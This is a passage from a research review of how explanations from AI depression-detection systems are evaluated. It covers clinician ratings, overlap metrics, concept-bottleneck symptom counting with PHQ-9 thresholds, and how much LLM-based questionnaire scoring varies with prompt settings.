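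The experts apparently saw explanations only for correct labels, because 209 is also the number of positive posts that WT5 identified. WT5's accuracy of 0.95 implies that it also labelled roughly 50 control posts positive, and it would have quoted something from each. A clinician using the system would see those quotations too. If the experts had seen and rejected them all, the share accepted by a majority would have fallen from 74% to just under 60%.

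### A combined score that hides differences

Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025) scored explanations that both quote the post and name symptoms. For *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, mental health professionals marked depressive passages in 1,017 social media posts and assigned each post to any of 12 symptom categories. Nine categories follow the DSM-5 criteria, and the others are social withdrawal, hopelessness and sensitivity to rejection. The researchers prompted three commercial models to explain the signs of depression in each post, and combined three measures:

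quality = 0.3 × span recall + 0.4 × symptom F1 + 0.3 × (coherence / 5)

Span recall compares the explanation with the experts' passages, and symptom F1 compares it with their symptom labels. GPT-4.1, which was also one of the models tested, rated coherence from 1 to 5. The last column below shows the score without coherence, with the other two weights kept in the same proportion.

| Model and prompt | Span recall | Symptom F1 | Coherence | Points from coherence | Quality | Without coherence |
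|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.934 | 0.296 | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4.1, with examples | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.987 | 0.299 | 0.707 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.932 | 0.296 | 0.700 | 0.577 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no examples | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.936 | 0.296 | 0.671 | 0.535 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with examples | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.952 | 0.297 | 0.670 | 0.533 |

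Coherence adds almost exactly 0.30 to every total, so a fluent explanation that matched none of the experts' passages or symptoms would still score about 0.30. Removing coherence widens the gap between the best and worst rows from 0.047 to 0.069 but doesn't change the order of the rows.

GPT-4.1's near-perfect ratings are odd. It was also supposed to judge whether each explanation correctly tied phrases to symptoms, and the models' symptom labels often differed from the experts' (F1 of about 0.6).

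Even without coherence, a single total hides a trade-off. GPT-4.1 without examples covered the most expert passages but had the lowest symptom F1. An explanation may cover more passages just because it quotes more of the post. In one published example, GPT-4.1's explanation contained all five of the experts' passages, a perfect span recall, but it quoted 65 of the post's 72 words, while the experts had marked 31. It also named six symptoms, which included four of the experts' five as well as fatigue and loss of interest, but it missed poor concentration.

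Span recall, which Bolegave and Bhattacharya call "faithfulness", measures only agreement with the experts' passages. An explanation that copied the whole post would score 1.00, whatever the model had based its answer on.

### Similarity to a psychologist's rationale

Written rationales need a different kind of reference. For *ReDSM5*, Bao and colleagues prompted Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to write rationales like those of the psychologist who had annotated the posts. They converted both sets into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and found an average similarity of 0.78. A second model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, judged accuracy, coverage and clarity, giving an average score of 0.62 out of 1.

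The similarity score of 0.78 is weak evidence that most of the rationales are near-paraphrases of the psychologist's. Bao and colleagues draw that conclusion because 0.78 is above 0.75, a threshold associated with the embedding model Sentence-BERT. But they used a different embedding model, whose scores may run higher. *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* used Sentence-BERT to compare another system's rationales with the same psychologist's. The average score was 0.597, and only 3.5% of the rationales exceeded 0.75, even though the comparison included only cases where the system correctly identified both the symptom and whether it was present. The embedding model may not explain the whole gap, because different models generated the two sets of rationales.

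The *ReDSM5* figures are also unrelated to a classifier's decisions, because the researchers scored the rationales independently of their symptom classifiers. The best of those classifiers had an accuracy of only 0.45.

### Better rationales from a small model

Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does Rationale Quality Matter?*, tried to improve rationales through distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The larger model wrote ten rationales for each depression post, GPT-4o scored them from 1 to 10 on how well they fit the DSM-5 criteria, and the small model learned from the highest-scoring one. The results table shows that selecting rationales improved detection in all but one of the 27 combinations of large model, small model and prompt. In the exception, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.9%, although Song and colleagues report an improvement in every combination.

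Two raters with psychology degrees then scored 270 rationales from 0 to 3. They rated professionality, meaning adherence to diagnostic standards, along with consistency and reliability. The table compares ordinary distillation with distillation from selected rationales, using GPT-3.5 as the larger model:

| Small model | Professionality, ordinary → selected | Detection accuracy, ordinary → selected |
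|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.96 → 2.44 | 84.4% → 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.85 → 2.55 | 80.5% → 81.4% |
| Mistral | 1.97 → 2.73 | 83.0% → 83.6% |

The rationales became much more professional, while accuracy rose by a percentage point or less. The models may have started to use different evidence without becoming much more accurate, or they may have learned to describe much the same decisions in better clinical language. Each training example put the label before the rationale, so the label did not depend on the rationale the model wrote after it.

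Song and colleagues also tested how well automatic scores match experts' ratings of professionality. GPT-4o's scores, based on the DSM-5, had a rank correlation of 0.565 with those ratings, while cosine similarity, the type of measure used for the 0.78 for *ReDSM5*, reached only 0.180. When GPT-4o judged the rationales by the PHQ-9, the correlation was 0.470. It was still 0.413 with the criteria for an anxiety disorder, so much of the agreement probably reflects a clinical style rather than a correct account of depression.

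### Clinician ratings from 2026

In four evaluations from 2026, clinicians reviewed explanations or extracted evidence. *Candidate Generation* and *DepressionAgent* assess text and video blogs. *R-GCRED* (Saidi and Almulla, 2026) extracts evidence of symptoms from interviews and social media, then uses it to estimate risk. *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder* has a different task, predicting which patients will recover, but includes the largest set of rated rationales.

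| Study | Raters | What they rated | Average out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Candidate Generation* | One psychiatrist, a coauthor | 32 rationales, half of them for wrong decisions | DSM-5 alignment 3.15; usefulness 2.52 |
| *DepressionAgent* | Five psychiatrists | Evidence and reasoning for 30 video blogs | Relevance 3.65; coherence 3.71; usefulness 3.21 |
| Saidi and Almulla | Two psychologists, one a coauthor, and a psychiatrist | Extracted evidence, apart from the final risk label | Overall 4.04 |
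| *Prediction of 12-Week Remission* | A psychiatrist and psychiatry residents, three in all | Rationales and treatment strategies for 256 correct predictions | Correctness 4.3; helpfulness 4.2 |

*Candidate Generation* shows how much ratings depend on the choice of cases. Its psychiatrist didn't know which decisions were wrong, but gave rationales for correct decisions an average of 3.52 for DSM-5 alignment and 2.73 for usefulness, compared with 2.11 and 1.90 for wrong decisions. The lower marks may partly reflect disagreement with the decisions themselves. The overall averages weight each type of case by how often it occurs, and about a quarter of the decisions were wrong. The exact figures are uncertain because a single rater scored eight rationales of each type, but the gap is a good reason to distrust the 4.3 for rationales that accompanied only correct predictions.

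The psychiatrists in *DepressionAgent* hardly agreed on which cases were good, with intraclass correlations of 0.067 for relevance and 0.289 for coherence. The intraclass correlation is 1 when raters give each case the same mark, and near 0 when marks for the same case are hardly more alike than marks for different cases. It can also be low because all the cases are of similar quality, so the average ratings may still be meaningful. At least half of the psychiatrists considered 9 of 10 examples reasonable for one of the system's reasoning steps and 11 of 12 for another, but Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was below 0.2 for both. The researchers therefore treat the ratings as evidence of plausibility, not clinical validity.

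Saidi and Almulla's three raters agreed much more closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74. Their task was narrower, since they judged pieces of extracted evidence rather than a whole argument. Experts may find it easier to agree on whether a sentence describes poor sleep than on whether an argument that someone is depressed is coherent.

The psychiatrists' comments in *DepressionAgent* are more informative than the averages. The psychiatrists found that the system mistook a general statement about suicide risk for the speaker's own experience, and background song lyrics for the speaker's words. It also took a complaint about uncomfortable bedding as evidence of a lasting sleep problem. A rater has to check the original recording or post to notice such errors.

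In both depression-detection studies that report usefulness and content separately, clinicians also judged the explanations' usefulness less favorably than their content. An explanation can cite the right symptoms without giving a psychiatrist new information.

### Correct labels without evidence

A system may also match the clinical label when the text contains too little evidence to justify it. In one example from *EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly predicts that someone has no sleep problem, although the interview never mentions sleep. Any quotation given as evidence for that label would be irrelevant or invented.

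Xu and colleagues examined 2,744 participant-symptom pairs from Chinese psychiatric interviews and E-DAIC, a collection of English interviews. They judged that 82.8% of the pairs lacked sufficient evidence in the transcript. In a smaller test of three models and four prompting methods on 87 pairs, 69.2% to 96.9% of the correct predictions lacked sufficient evidence.

Those figures depend on a strict standard. Three language models, not clinicians, made the judgements behind the main reference. Showing that a symptom was absent required evidence against every part of it, and no combination met that requirement, so every correct prediction of "absent" counted as unsupported. Evidence was also insufficient for 76% of the symptoms that the clinical scores recorded as present. It was sufficient for 74.1% of combinations from the Chinese interviews, but only 1.9% of those from E-DAIC. Clinicians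 should therefore rate explanations with the transcript in front of them and be able to answer "not enough evidence".

### Why agreement cannot rank quotations and rationales by faithfulness

The scores for quotations and generated rationales are not on a common scale. Token F1 gives a generated rationale a lower score when it doesn't use the post's words. Comparing embeddings with a psychologist's rationale favours generated rationales, because a clinical sentence resembles the reference in style as well as content. None of the clinician studies had the same experts rate both a quotation and a generated rationale for the same decision.

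Even a fair comparison of clinical agreement would not measure faithfulness, because an explanation can match the annotators' choices without reflecting the classifier's reasons. In the ten-system study, the separate explainers had no information about how the classifier decided, yet they matched the annotators' choices nearly as well as WT5 on the combined data and better than WT5 on BDI-Sen alone.

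Bao and colleagues report that discussions with experts suggested a preference for abstractive explanations, like those one expert would give another. This preference is a good reason to develop written rationales for clinicians, but it doesn't show how classifiers decide.

Researchers could test whether clinicians' ratings are any guide to faithfulness by training a classifier to respond only to mentions of breakups, then asking clinicians to rate explanations of its labels. The clinicians would probably mark down an explanation that cited the breakup, even though it would be the faithful one.

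## Does building the questionnaire into the classifier help?

Developers can also design a classifier so that its label depends only on the symptoms it reports. This makes clear which symptoms determined the label, though it leaves open why the model found them in the text. However, in the most detailed comparison so far, counting symptoms missed most of the posts that annotators had labelled severe.

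### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, named this design a concept bottleneck. It has two steps:

symptoms = g(text)

label = f(symptoms)

Here g is usually a large neural network, while f can be a small model or a written rule. Koh and colleagues trained one image model to grade arthritis from ten features of a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs, and another to identify birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The bottleneck did not increase the average error on the X-rays, which was 0.42 to 0.44 compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, it raised the error rate from 17.5% to between 20% and 24%.

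A user can also correct a concept and recalculate the label. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially. They warn that editing a concept means little if the model predicts that concept badly.

For mental health, the second step can follow a diagnostic manual. *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis* (2025) turns criteria from ICD-11, the World Health Organization's manual, into a logic program. The program separates core symptoms from qualifying ones, requires them to have lasted more than two weeks, and counts each group. *Logic-LM* (2023) similarly uses a language model to translate logic problems into symbols and a program to solve them. The paper's guarantee of faithful reasoning holds only if the translation is correct, and in depression detection, translating text into symptoms is the hard part.

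### Which step is faithful by construction

The longer invented post reads, "I've barely slept since the breakup. I don't care about football any more. My brother feels worthless. I'm eating fine, though." Chen's extraction prompt tells a model to mark each PHQ-9 symptom as present, absent or unclear. A correct answer marks sleep problems and loss of interest as present, appetite problems as absent, and the other six as unclear. A program then counts the symptoms marked present and compares the total with fixed thresholds of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5:

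- no symptoms: minimum
- one or two: mild
- three or four: moderate
- five or more: severe

The count is 2, so the label is "mild".

The marks fully explain the label, so a reader can work out what would have changed it without rerunning the model. Removing the sleep mark leaves a count of 1, which is still "mild", and removing both marks gives "minimum". If the model had wrongly marked worthlessness as present, the count would be 3 and the label "moderate". A clinician who saw the supporting quotation, "My brother feels worthless", could delete that mark and restore the label to "mild".

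A bottleneck guarantees that the label depends on the symptom marks, but not that the marks depend on the text quoted as evidence. The model might mark sleep problems because of the word "breakup" and then quote "barely slept", which would hide the influence of the breakup. Finding this out would still take a counterfactual test, in which a tester edits the post and runs the extraction again. The bottleneck does show that such tests should be applied to the step from text to marks.

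### Information that leaks through the symptoms

Even the first guarantee weakens if the model passes on more than whether each symptom is present. Suppose a classifier gives sleep problems a score of 0.81 when a post mentions a breakup and 0.79 when it doesn't. Both scores mean "present", but a second model trained on the scores could learn to treat the difference as a sign of depression. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training requires each component to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. In the worst case, one component could encode the entire input.

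*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, a concept's representation contains more information about the label than the true concept would. In inter-concept leakage, it contains information about other concepts. The paper also counts as leakage any route that carries information to the label without passing through the concepts, though it notes that closing such routes can substantially reduce accuracy.

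Converting each score to "present" or "not present" partly solves the problem, because 0.81 and 0.79 then become the same mark. It doesn't help if the breakup pushes a borderline score over the threshold.

### Nine symptom classifiers on Reddit

Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) built an early depression classifier of this kind in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*. They trained nine symptom classifiers, one for each PHQ-9 item, on top of the transformer BERT. They lacked labelled posts, so they collected phrases such as "can't sleep" and treated posts containing them as positive examples, after filtering out denials, hypothetical statements and posts about other people. A second model used the nine results for each of a person's posts to predict whether that person was depressed. They froze the symptom classifiers while training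 this second model so that the depression labels could not make the sleep classifier, for example, detect something else.

They used three Reddit datasets to compare versions that passed on different amounts of information. The table shows their average F1 scores over the three cases where training and test data came from the same dataset, and over the six where they came from different ones.

| Input to the depression model | Same dataset | Different dataset |
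|---|---|---|
| Number of matching phrases | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Nine symptom scores | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Nine symptom vectors | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Nine scores and a tenth, freely trained one | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| BERT's full output, no bottleneck | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The unconstrained model did much better on the dataset it was trained on but usually worse on the others. The version with symptom vectors had a significantly higher F1 in five of the six transfers, and the sixth showed no significant difference. The gains were largest for models trained on a dataset that took its depressed users from a depression forum and its other users from the general forum AskReddit. An unconstrained model could separate these groups by topic or style, which is evidently why the bottleneck helped most there. Models trained on this dataset averaged 0.38 on the other two with symptom scores and 0.19 without a bottleneck.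 For models trained on the other two datasets, the corresponding averages were 0.46 and 0.44.

The vectors are a loose bottleneck because each is a hidden layer of a symptom classifier and may contain much more than the symptom. The version that uses scores is easier to follow and transferred about as well on average.

The model was weak at identifying symptoms from text. On 900 samples labelled by three annotators, F1 ranged from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for eating problems, with 0.64 for sleep. About three quarters of the loss-of-interest samples and two thirds of the sleep samples were positive. If these scores are for the positive class, as in the rest of the paper, marking every sample as positive would have given an F1 of about 0.86 for loss of interest and 0.81 for sleep. Nguyen and colleagues mention false positives such as "I completely lost my interest in him". A clinician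 who saw "loss of interest" among the reasons for a label could trust that it had contributed to the label, but should not trust that the text showed the symptom.

### Symptoms as extra tasks

Zirikly and Dredze trained a small neural network to predict depression and, as auxiliary tasks, the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. They compared it with logistic regression and another small neural network, each of which predicted one label at a time. All the models used weighted word counts from tweets, and none was a transformer.

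Auxiliary tasks are not a bottleneck, because the depression label doesn't pass through the symptom predictions. Learning to predict symptoms may still change which features the network uses. Koh and colleagues give a simple check, which is to change a predicted concept and see whether the label changes. In a model with auxiliary tasks, changing "sleep problems" from yes to no would leave the depression label the same.

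Zirikly and Dredze first scored each model's top ten LIME words for the depression label against their 105 annotated tweets. They then pooled these words with LIME's highest-ranked words for the symptom predictions and again kept the top ten. The table shows recall.

| Model | Words for depression | Words for depression and symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.610 | 0.629 |
| Small network, one task | 0.267 | 0.276 |
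| Small network, all tasks | 0.524 | 0.533 |

With 105 tweets, the differences amount to only two more matches for logistic regression and one more for each network. The gap between the two networks is larger, but the one-task network had failed at its task. Its recall of 1 and precision of 0.249 are what a model would get by labelling every test tweet depressive. Logistic regression had the best recall even without the symptom words.

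Zirikly and Dredze acknowledge that words from separate symptom models can't technically explain the depression model's output. They argue that these words could still direct a clinician's attention to relevant parts of a tweet, which is a claim about usefulness rather than faithfulness.

### Counting symptoms against asking for a label

Chen's 2026 study tests a much stricter bottleneck with current language models. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that runs locally, and two frontier models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each labelled 706 test posts from each of two Reddit corpora. DepSeverity has four severity labels, and DepSign, which comes from mental-health forums, has three: not depressed, moderate and severe. Chen compared three designs:

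- direct: the model returns only a severity label
- chain of thought: the model reasons about the symptoms, then gives a label
- extraction: the model marks the nine PHQ-9 symptoms and quotes the evidence for each one present, and a program counts them

In the third design, the prompt doesn't mention severity labels. The program's thresholds were either fixed or fitted. The fixed thresholds use the DSM-5 minimum of five symptoms for "severe". DSM-5 gives no cutoffs for one to four symptoms, so Chen divided those counts evenly for DepSeverity and labelled them all "moderate" for DepSign. The fitted thresholds are those that gave the best agreement on 600 labelled posts.

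The choice of thresholds alone can move the invented post, with its count of 2, across three severity levels:

| Thresholds | Where they come from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 | Fixed, for DepSeverity | Mild |
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | Fitted on DepSeverity for DeepSeek and Claude | Moderate |
| 0.5, 1, 1.5 | Fitted on DepSeverity for Qwen | Severe |

All three labels follow faithfully from the same two marks, so a clinician needs to see the thresholds as well as the symptoms. Qwen's fitted thresholds are so low because it found an average of only 0.26 symptoms per post. A rule that required five symptoms would almost never have returned "severe".

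The main results are below. Each cell gives the weighted kappa with the corpus labels, followed in brackets by the number of severe posts that received a lower label.

| Corpus and model | Direct | Chain of thought | Extraction, fixed | Extraction, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepSeverity (56 severe), Qwen | 0.29 (29) | 0.34 (34) | 0.32 (56) | 0.49 (43) |
| DepSeverity, DeepSeek | 0.22 (16) | 0.50 (42) | 0.42 (55) | 0.53 (49) |
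| DepSeverity, Claude | 0.30 (33) | 0.46 (41) | 0.40 (55) | 0.50 (49) |
| DepSign (50 severe), Qwen | 0.16 (13) | 0.11 (10) | 0.26 (47) | 0.26 (48) |
| DepSign, DeepSeek | 0.11 (9) | 0.23 (16) | 0.21 (42) | 0.20 (49) |
| DepSign, Claude | 0.15 (17) | 0.22 (19) | 0.21 (42) | 0.19 (36) |

On DepSeverity, extraction with fitted thresholds has the highest kappa for every model, but the thresholds were fitted on 600 labels that the chain-of-thought prompt did not use. With fixed thresholds, extraction did worse than chain of thought for all three models. For the frontier models, extraction was not significantly better than chain of thought on either corpus, with either kind of threshold.

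Qwen is the exception, but its gain from the fixed rule came mostly from correcting its overuse of the "severe" label. On DepSign, its chain-of-thought answers labelled 526 of the 706 posts severe, although only 50 were. The fixed rule labelled 38 severe and raised kappa by 0.143. When Chen used the same 600 labels to correct the chain-of-thought answers, for example by lowering every "severe" to "moderate", the rule's advantage fell to 0.036, which was not significant.

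### What makes extraction easier to audit

The frontier models' quotations appeared word for word in the post 97.7% to 100% of the time. Qwen's did so 92.4% of the time on DepSeverity and 80.9% on DepSign. Chen calls the extraction faithful on this basis, but these figures measure only whether the quotations match the post.

Extraction was also more stable than chain of thought. Chen ran the same prompts twice on DepSeverity with the two frontier models. Between runs, chain of thought changed 105 labels for one model and 132 for the other, or 15% and 19% of the posts. Extraction changed 21 and 29, or 3% and 4%. This stability helps with auditing, since an explanation is hard to check if the label may change on the next run. Some of it probably comes from the corpus, though. The models found no symptoms in most DepSeverity posts, and a count that stays at zero always gives the same label.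 Chen did not repeat the test on DepSign, where the frontier models found about five times as many symptoms.

### Why counting misses severe posts

With fixed thresholds, extraction missed 42 of the 50 severe DepSign posts for each of the two frontier models, while chain of thought missed 16 for one and 19 for the other. Direct prompting missed even fewer, but it rated 47% to 77% of all posts above their correct level, so a clinic using it would face many false alarms.

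The DepSeverity misses are harder to interpret. Its posts come from forums about topics such as anxiety, relationships and homelessness, none of them about depression. Chen, who has worked with clinicians but isn't one, reread 25 of the severe posts without seeing their labels and found no depressive content in 13, so some of the misses may be labeling errors. On DepSign, Chen's own labels agreed with the corpus about as well as the frontier models' chain-of-thought labels did, so its misses are more credible.

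Chen also ran an experiment to find out which part of the design loses the severe posts. The models first wrote a line for each PHQ-9 symptom, marking it as present, absent or unclear, and then chose the severity label themselves. Chen compared this label with the one the fixed counting rule gave for the same lines:

| Corpus | Severe posts missed, model chooses the label | Severe posts missed, program counts the same marks |
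|---|---|---|
| DepSeverity (56 severe) | 40–44 | 55–56 |
| DepSign (50 severe), frontier models and Qwen | 13–19 | 37–44 |

Using the questionnaire did little harm. The loss came from counting symptoms to decide the label, which is also the step that makes the label easy to verify. A model that predicts the label directly can use how strongly a symptom is expressed, or anything else in the post, so a reader can't be sure that the listed symptoms explain the label.

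Counting symptoms gives each one equal weight. A post containing only "I don't want to be alive any more" has a count of 1, so the fixed rule for DepSeverity labels it mild. A developer could sensibly add a rule that sends any post with an item 9 mark to a clinician, but this would correct few of the misses on DepSeverity, where only 3 of the 56 severe test posts mention self-harm.

A better rule might miss fewer cases while keeping the bottleneck. Chen trained a small model to predict severity on DepSeverity from the same nine marks alone, giving rare labels more weight. It missed 14 to 26 of the 56 severe posts, compared with 43 to 49 for the count with fitted thresholds, but its kappa was lower, at 0.42 to 0.45. Developers can therefore keep the bottleneck and miss fewer severe cases if they accept lower overall agreement.

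### Scoring each item from 0 to 3

Chen's marks record only whether a symptom is present, and Chen suggests that graded scores might narrow the gap with chain of thought. Two other recent systems use graded scores on E-DAIC interviews. In the E-DAIC test set, 21 of the 56 participants scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8.

Chen and Peng (2026), in *HiMA-MDD*, divided the work among several prompted copies of one language model. Some copies score groups of symptoms from selected passages, and another reviews the scores. A program adds the eight scores and applies the cut-off of 10. The system records the quoted evidence and every revision. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply these counts:

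| Method | At-risk participants found, of 21 | False alarms, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt without examples | 7 | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 10 | 3 |
| AgentMental, an earlier multi-agent system | 18 | 11 |
| HiMA-MDD | 14 | 4 |
| HiMA-MDD, recalibrated | 13 | 1 |

Every method in this table scored the eight items and added them up, so the comparison doesn't test the bottleneck itself. Systems with the same final rule missed between 3 and 14 of the 21 people, depending on how they scored the items.

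Recalibration raised accuracy from 80% to 84%, but it also missed one more person and weakened the explanation. It replaces each item score with the output of a regression formula, whose inputs include the model's stated confidence and details of the audio. Chen and Peng's evidence record isn't updated to match, so it still explains the original scores. For example, the record might justify a sleep score of 2 with quotations, while the final total uses a 1.

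Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, also predict eight item scores and add them up, but their model first estimates a shared level of severity, θ. In the usual form of such a model, the probability of scoring at least 1 on an item is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

The parameter a controls how sharply the item responds to severity, and b is the severity at which p reaches one half. For sleep, the fitted values are a = 1.16 and b = −0.89, so if θ rises from 0 to 1, p rises from 0.74 to 0.90. Talking about failure could raise θ, and therefore the predicted sleep score, even if the participant never mentioned sleep. The total is still exactly the sum of the items, but a clinician shouldn't read the items as eight separate findings.

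This structure improved the predictions slightly. Replacing it with eight independent item predictors raised the root mean square error of the total from 4.13 to 4.33 points. The model still missed 10 of the 21 at-risk participants, partly because its predictions were too close to the middle of the scale.

### Silence about a symptom is not its absence

The five-symptom threshold assumes that the person was asked about all nine symptoms, which isn't true of someone writing a post. In the invented post, two symptoms are present, one is absent and six are unclear, so the writer could have from two to eight. A program that counts only the present symptoms treats the unclear ones as absent and returns "mild", but the post supports only "at least mild".

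The models rarely marked a symptom as absent, and changing the instructions made little difference. Chen tried a prompt that also let the models mark a symptom as absent if a post described its opposite, such as sleeping well, and asked them to support each "absent" with a quotation. DeepSeek then marked symptoms as absent in 0.35% of judgements, up from 0.30%. Better extraction can't supply this information because the posts don't contain it.

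A longer questionnaire makes it easier to reach five symptoms but doesn't solve this problem. When Chen used the 21 items of the BDI-II with the same thresholds, the frontier models missed 30 and 26 of the severe DepSign posts instead of 42. They still missed more than with chain of thought, and their overall agreement was lower.

Interviews can leave gaps too. In Tang and colleagues' model, sleep, tiredness, appetite and movement were less informative about severity than the four items about mood and thinking. They attribute this to how much participants talk about each symptom, and conclude that an interviewer would have to ask about the physical ones directly. HiMA-MDD flags items with too little evidence or no information about frequency, but it still has to score each one from 0 to 3 to calculate a total. Reporting a range would be more accurate. If six items add up to 8 and the interview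 never covers the other two, the PHQ-8 total could be anywhere from 8 to 14, so it is unclear whether the person reaches the cut-off of 10.

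## Can a person's own PHQ-9 answers validate an explanation?

A person's PHQ-9 answers can confirm that the person reported the symptoms named in an explanation, and roughly how often those symptoms occurred, but not that the symptoms led to the model's score.

Clinicians who label a post judge which symptoms its text supports. A questionnaire records what the writer experienced over two weeks, whether or not the text mentions it. If a model gives someone a 2 for sleep, a tester can compare that score with the person's own answer to item 3.

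### Texts that come with answers

The comparison requires text and answers from the same people at about the same time. Most researchers use DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, whose participants filled in the PHQ-8 and talked to a virtual interviewer. E-DAIC adds 86 newer interviews to the 189 in DAIC-WOZ. Lin (2026) had PHQ-8 totals for all 189 DAIC-WOZ participants but complete item answers for only 141 (*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*). Tang and colleagues used item answers from all 275 people in E-DAIC.

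Most social media corpora contain no questionnaire answers. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *DepressLLM* that the labels in these corpora often come from keywords or from users who state a diagnosis, and that researchers often assume everyone else is healthy. eRisk is an exception, because some of its users filled in the BDI-II.

Even when a person's PHQ-9 answers are available, their ordinary posts may contain too little about symptoms. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, list earlier studies of Facebook posts and text messages in which predicted and reported scores correlated at only 0.29 to 0.39. Their model reached 0.67 on conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot whose users often describe their mood and sleep. However, the model returns only a total score, so there is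 no explanation to check.

### A correct total can hide the wrong symptoms

In this invented example, a model predicts a person's PHQ-8 total exactly:

| | Interest | Mood | Sleep | Tiredness | Appetite | Self-worth | Concentration | Movement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's answers | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Model's scores | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

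The screening decision is also correct, but only one of the eight item scores is. The model's scores fit someone who feels low and has lost interest in things, while the person mainly reports bad sleep and exhaustion.

Real systems also predict totals better than items. On E-DAIC's 56 test interviews, Tang and colleagues' model had a concordance correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.762 for the total but an average of 0.567 for the items. Its rounded item scores exactly matched people's answers 36% of the time for tiredness, the lowest rate, and 65% for low mood, the highest. The scores were within one point 88% to 98% of the time, depending on the item.

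The second range is less impressive than it looks, because few people answered "nearly every day". Across all 275 interviews, that answer made up 3.3% to 17.5% of responses, depending on the item, so a program that always answered 1 would be within one point for the other 82.5% to 96.7% of people. For slowness or restlessness, a program that always answered 0 would exactly match the 74.5% who answered "not at all", which is higher than the model's exact-match rate on any item. The comparison is approximate because the model's results cover only the test interviews. The model's training also gave extra weight to rare answers, which may have reduced its exact matches on common ones.

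Tang and colleagues found the largest errors on the sleep and tiredness items, whose answers were the most evenly spread. They conclude that accuracy varied with the spread of the answers, not with how directly people talked about a symptom. Studies should therefore report each item's accuracy next to the accuracy of always guessing its most common answer.

### One interview, 880 raters

Agreement with self-report also depends on how researchers ask a model for a score. Lin treated each way of asking as a separate rater, which gave 880 raters across 11 open models. Each rater received one of five instructions and either the whole conversation or only the participant's words. Some raters scored the eight items and added them up. They answered in digits, in letters from A for "not at all" to D for "nearly every day", or in the same letters reversed. Other raters estimated the total directly.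 Lin took either the most probable answer or the average of the answers weighted by probability.

Every rater scored all 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews and flagged people with a total score of 10 or more. Lin finalized the analysis code before comparing any scores with the participants' answers. Lin then split the variation in total scores by source for the 330 raters that used probability-weighted item scores.

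| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of model | 30.0% |
| Model combined with answer format | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between participants | 10.5% |
| Participant combined with model | 8.1% |
| Instruction | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| All other combinations | 22.0% |

The standard deviation was about 2.6 PHQ-8 points between models and 1.6 between people. Together, all the sources of variance that involve the participants, including combinations with other sources, account for only 31% of the total.

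Adding five points to everyone's score increases the first share without changing who scores highest, so Lin also calculated the AUC. This is the chance that a rater gives a higher score to a random person who screened positive on the PHQ-8 than to a random person who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Of the 880 raters, 540 had an AUC of at least 0.70. But on average, two raters chosen at random from these 540 made opposite screening decisions for 40% of participants.

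The typical settings of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, show how this happens. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people like the participants, 30 would screen positive on the questionnaire. Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Lin separates such differences with this formula:

disagreement = |share A flags − share B flags| + 2 × the smaller of (share only A flags, share only B flags)

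For Qwen and Mistral, the first term alone is |0.24 − 0.80| = 0.56. Among the 540 raters, it accounted for 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, so most of the disagreement was about how many people to flag, which a different cut-off can change. But raters also ranked people differently. Lin took the raters that used weighted averages and had an AUC of at least 0.70, and had each select the same number of people. Two of them still disagreed on 18% of participants.

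Some of the variation came from details with no clinical meaning. Reversing the answer letters changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, and by up to 85. An instruction to score undiscussed symptoms as "not at all" lowered the share by a median of 27 points. This instruction treats symptoms that weren't discussed as absent, so it changes what the score means.

The 40% disagreement is partly due to the choice of raters. Lin included models with as few as one billion parameters, and some rated poorly. Among the 75 raters with an AUC, sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.70, disagreement was 12%, but a clinic would already need questionnaire answers to identify those raters. Among 44 raters chosen for their sensible settings, without using the answers, disagreement was 31%.

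The largest model had 21 billion parameters, and none of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Current frontier models may vary less. Larger models ranked people better in this study, but even Qwen2.5 14B, which had the highest median AUC, flagged from 1% to 82% of participants depending on its settings.

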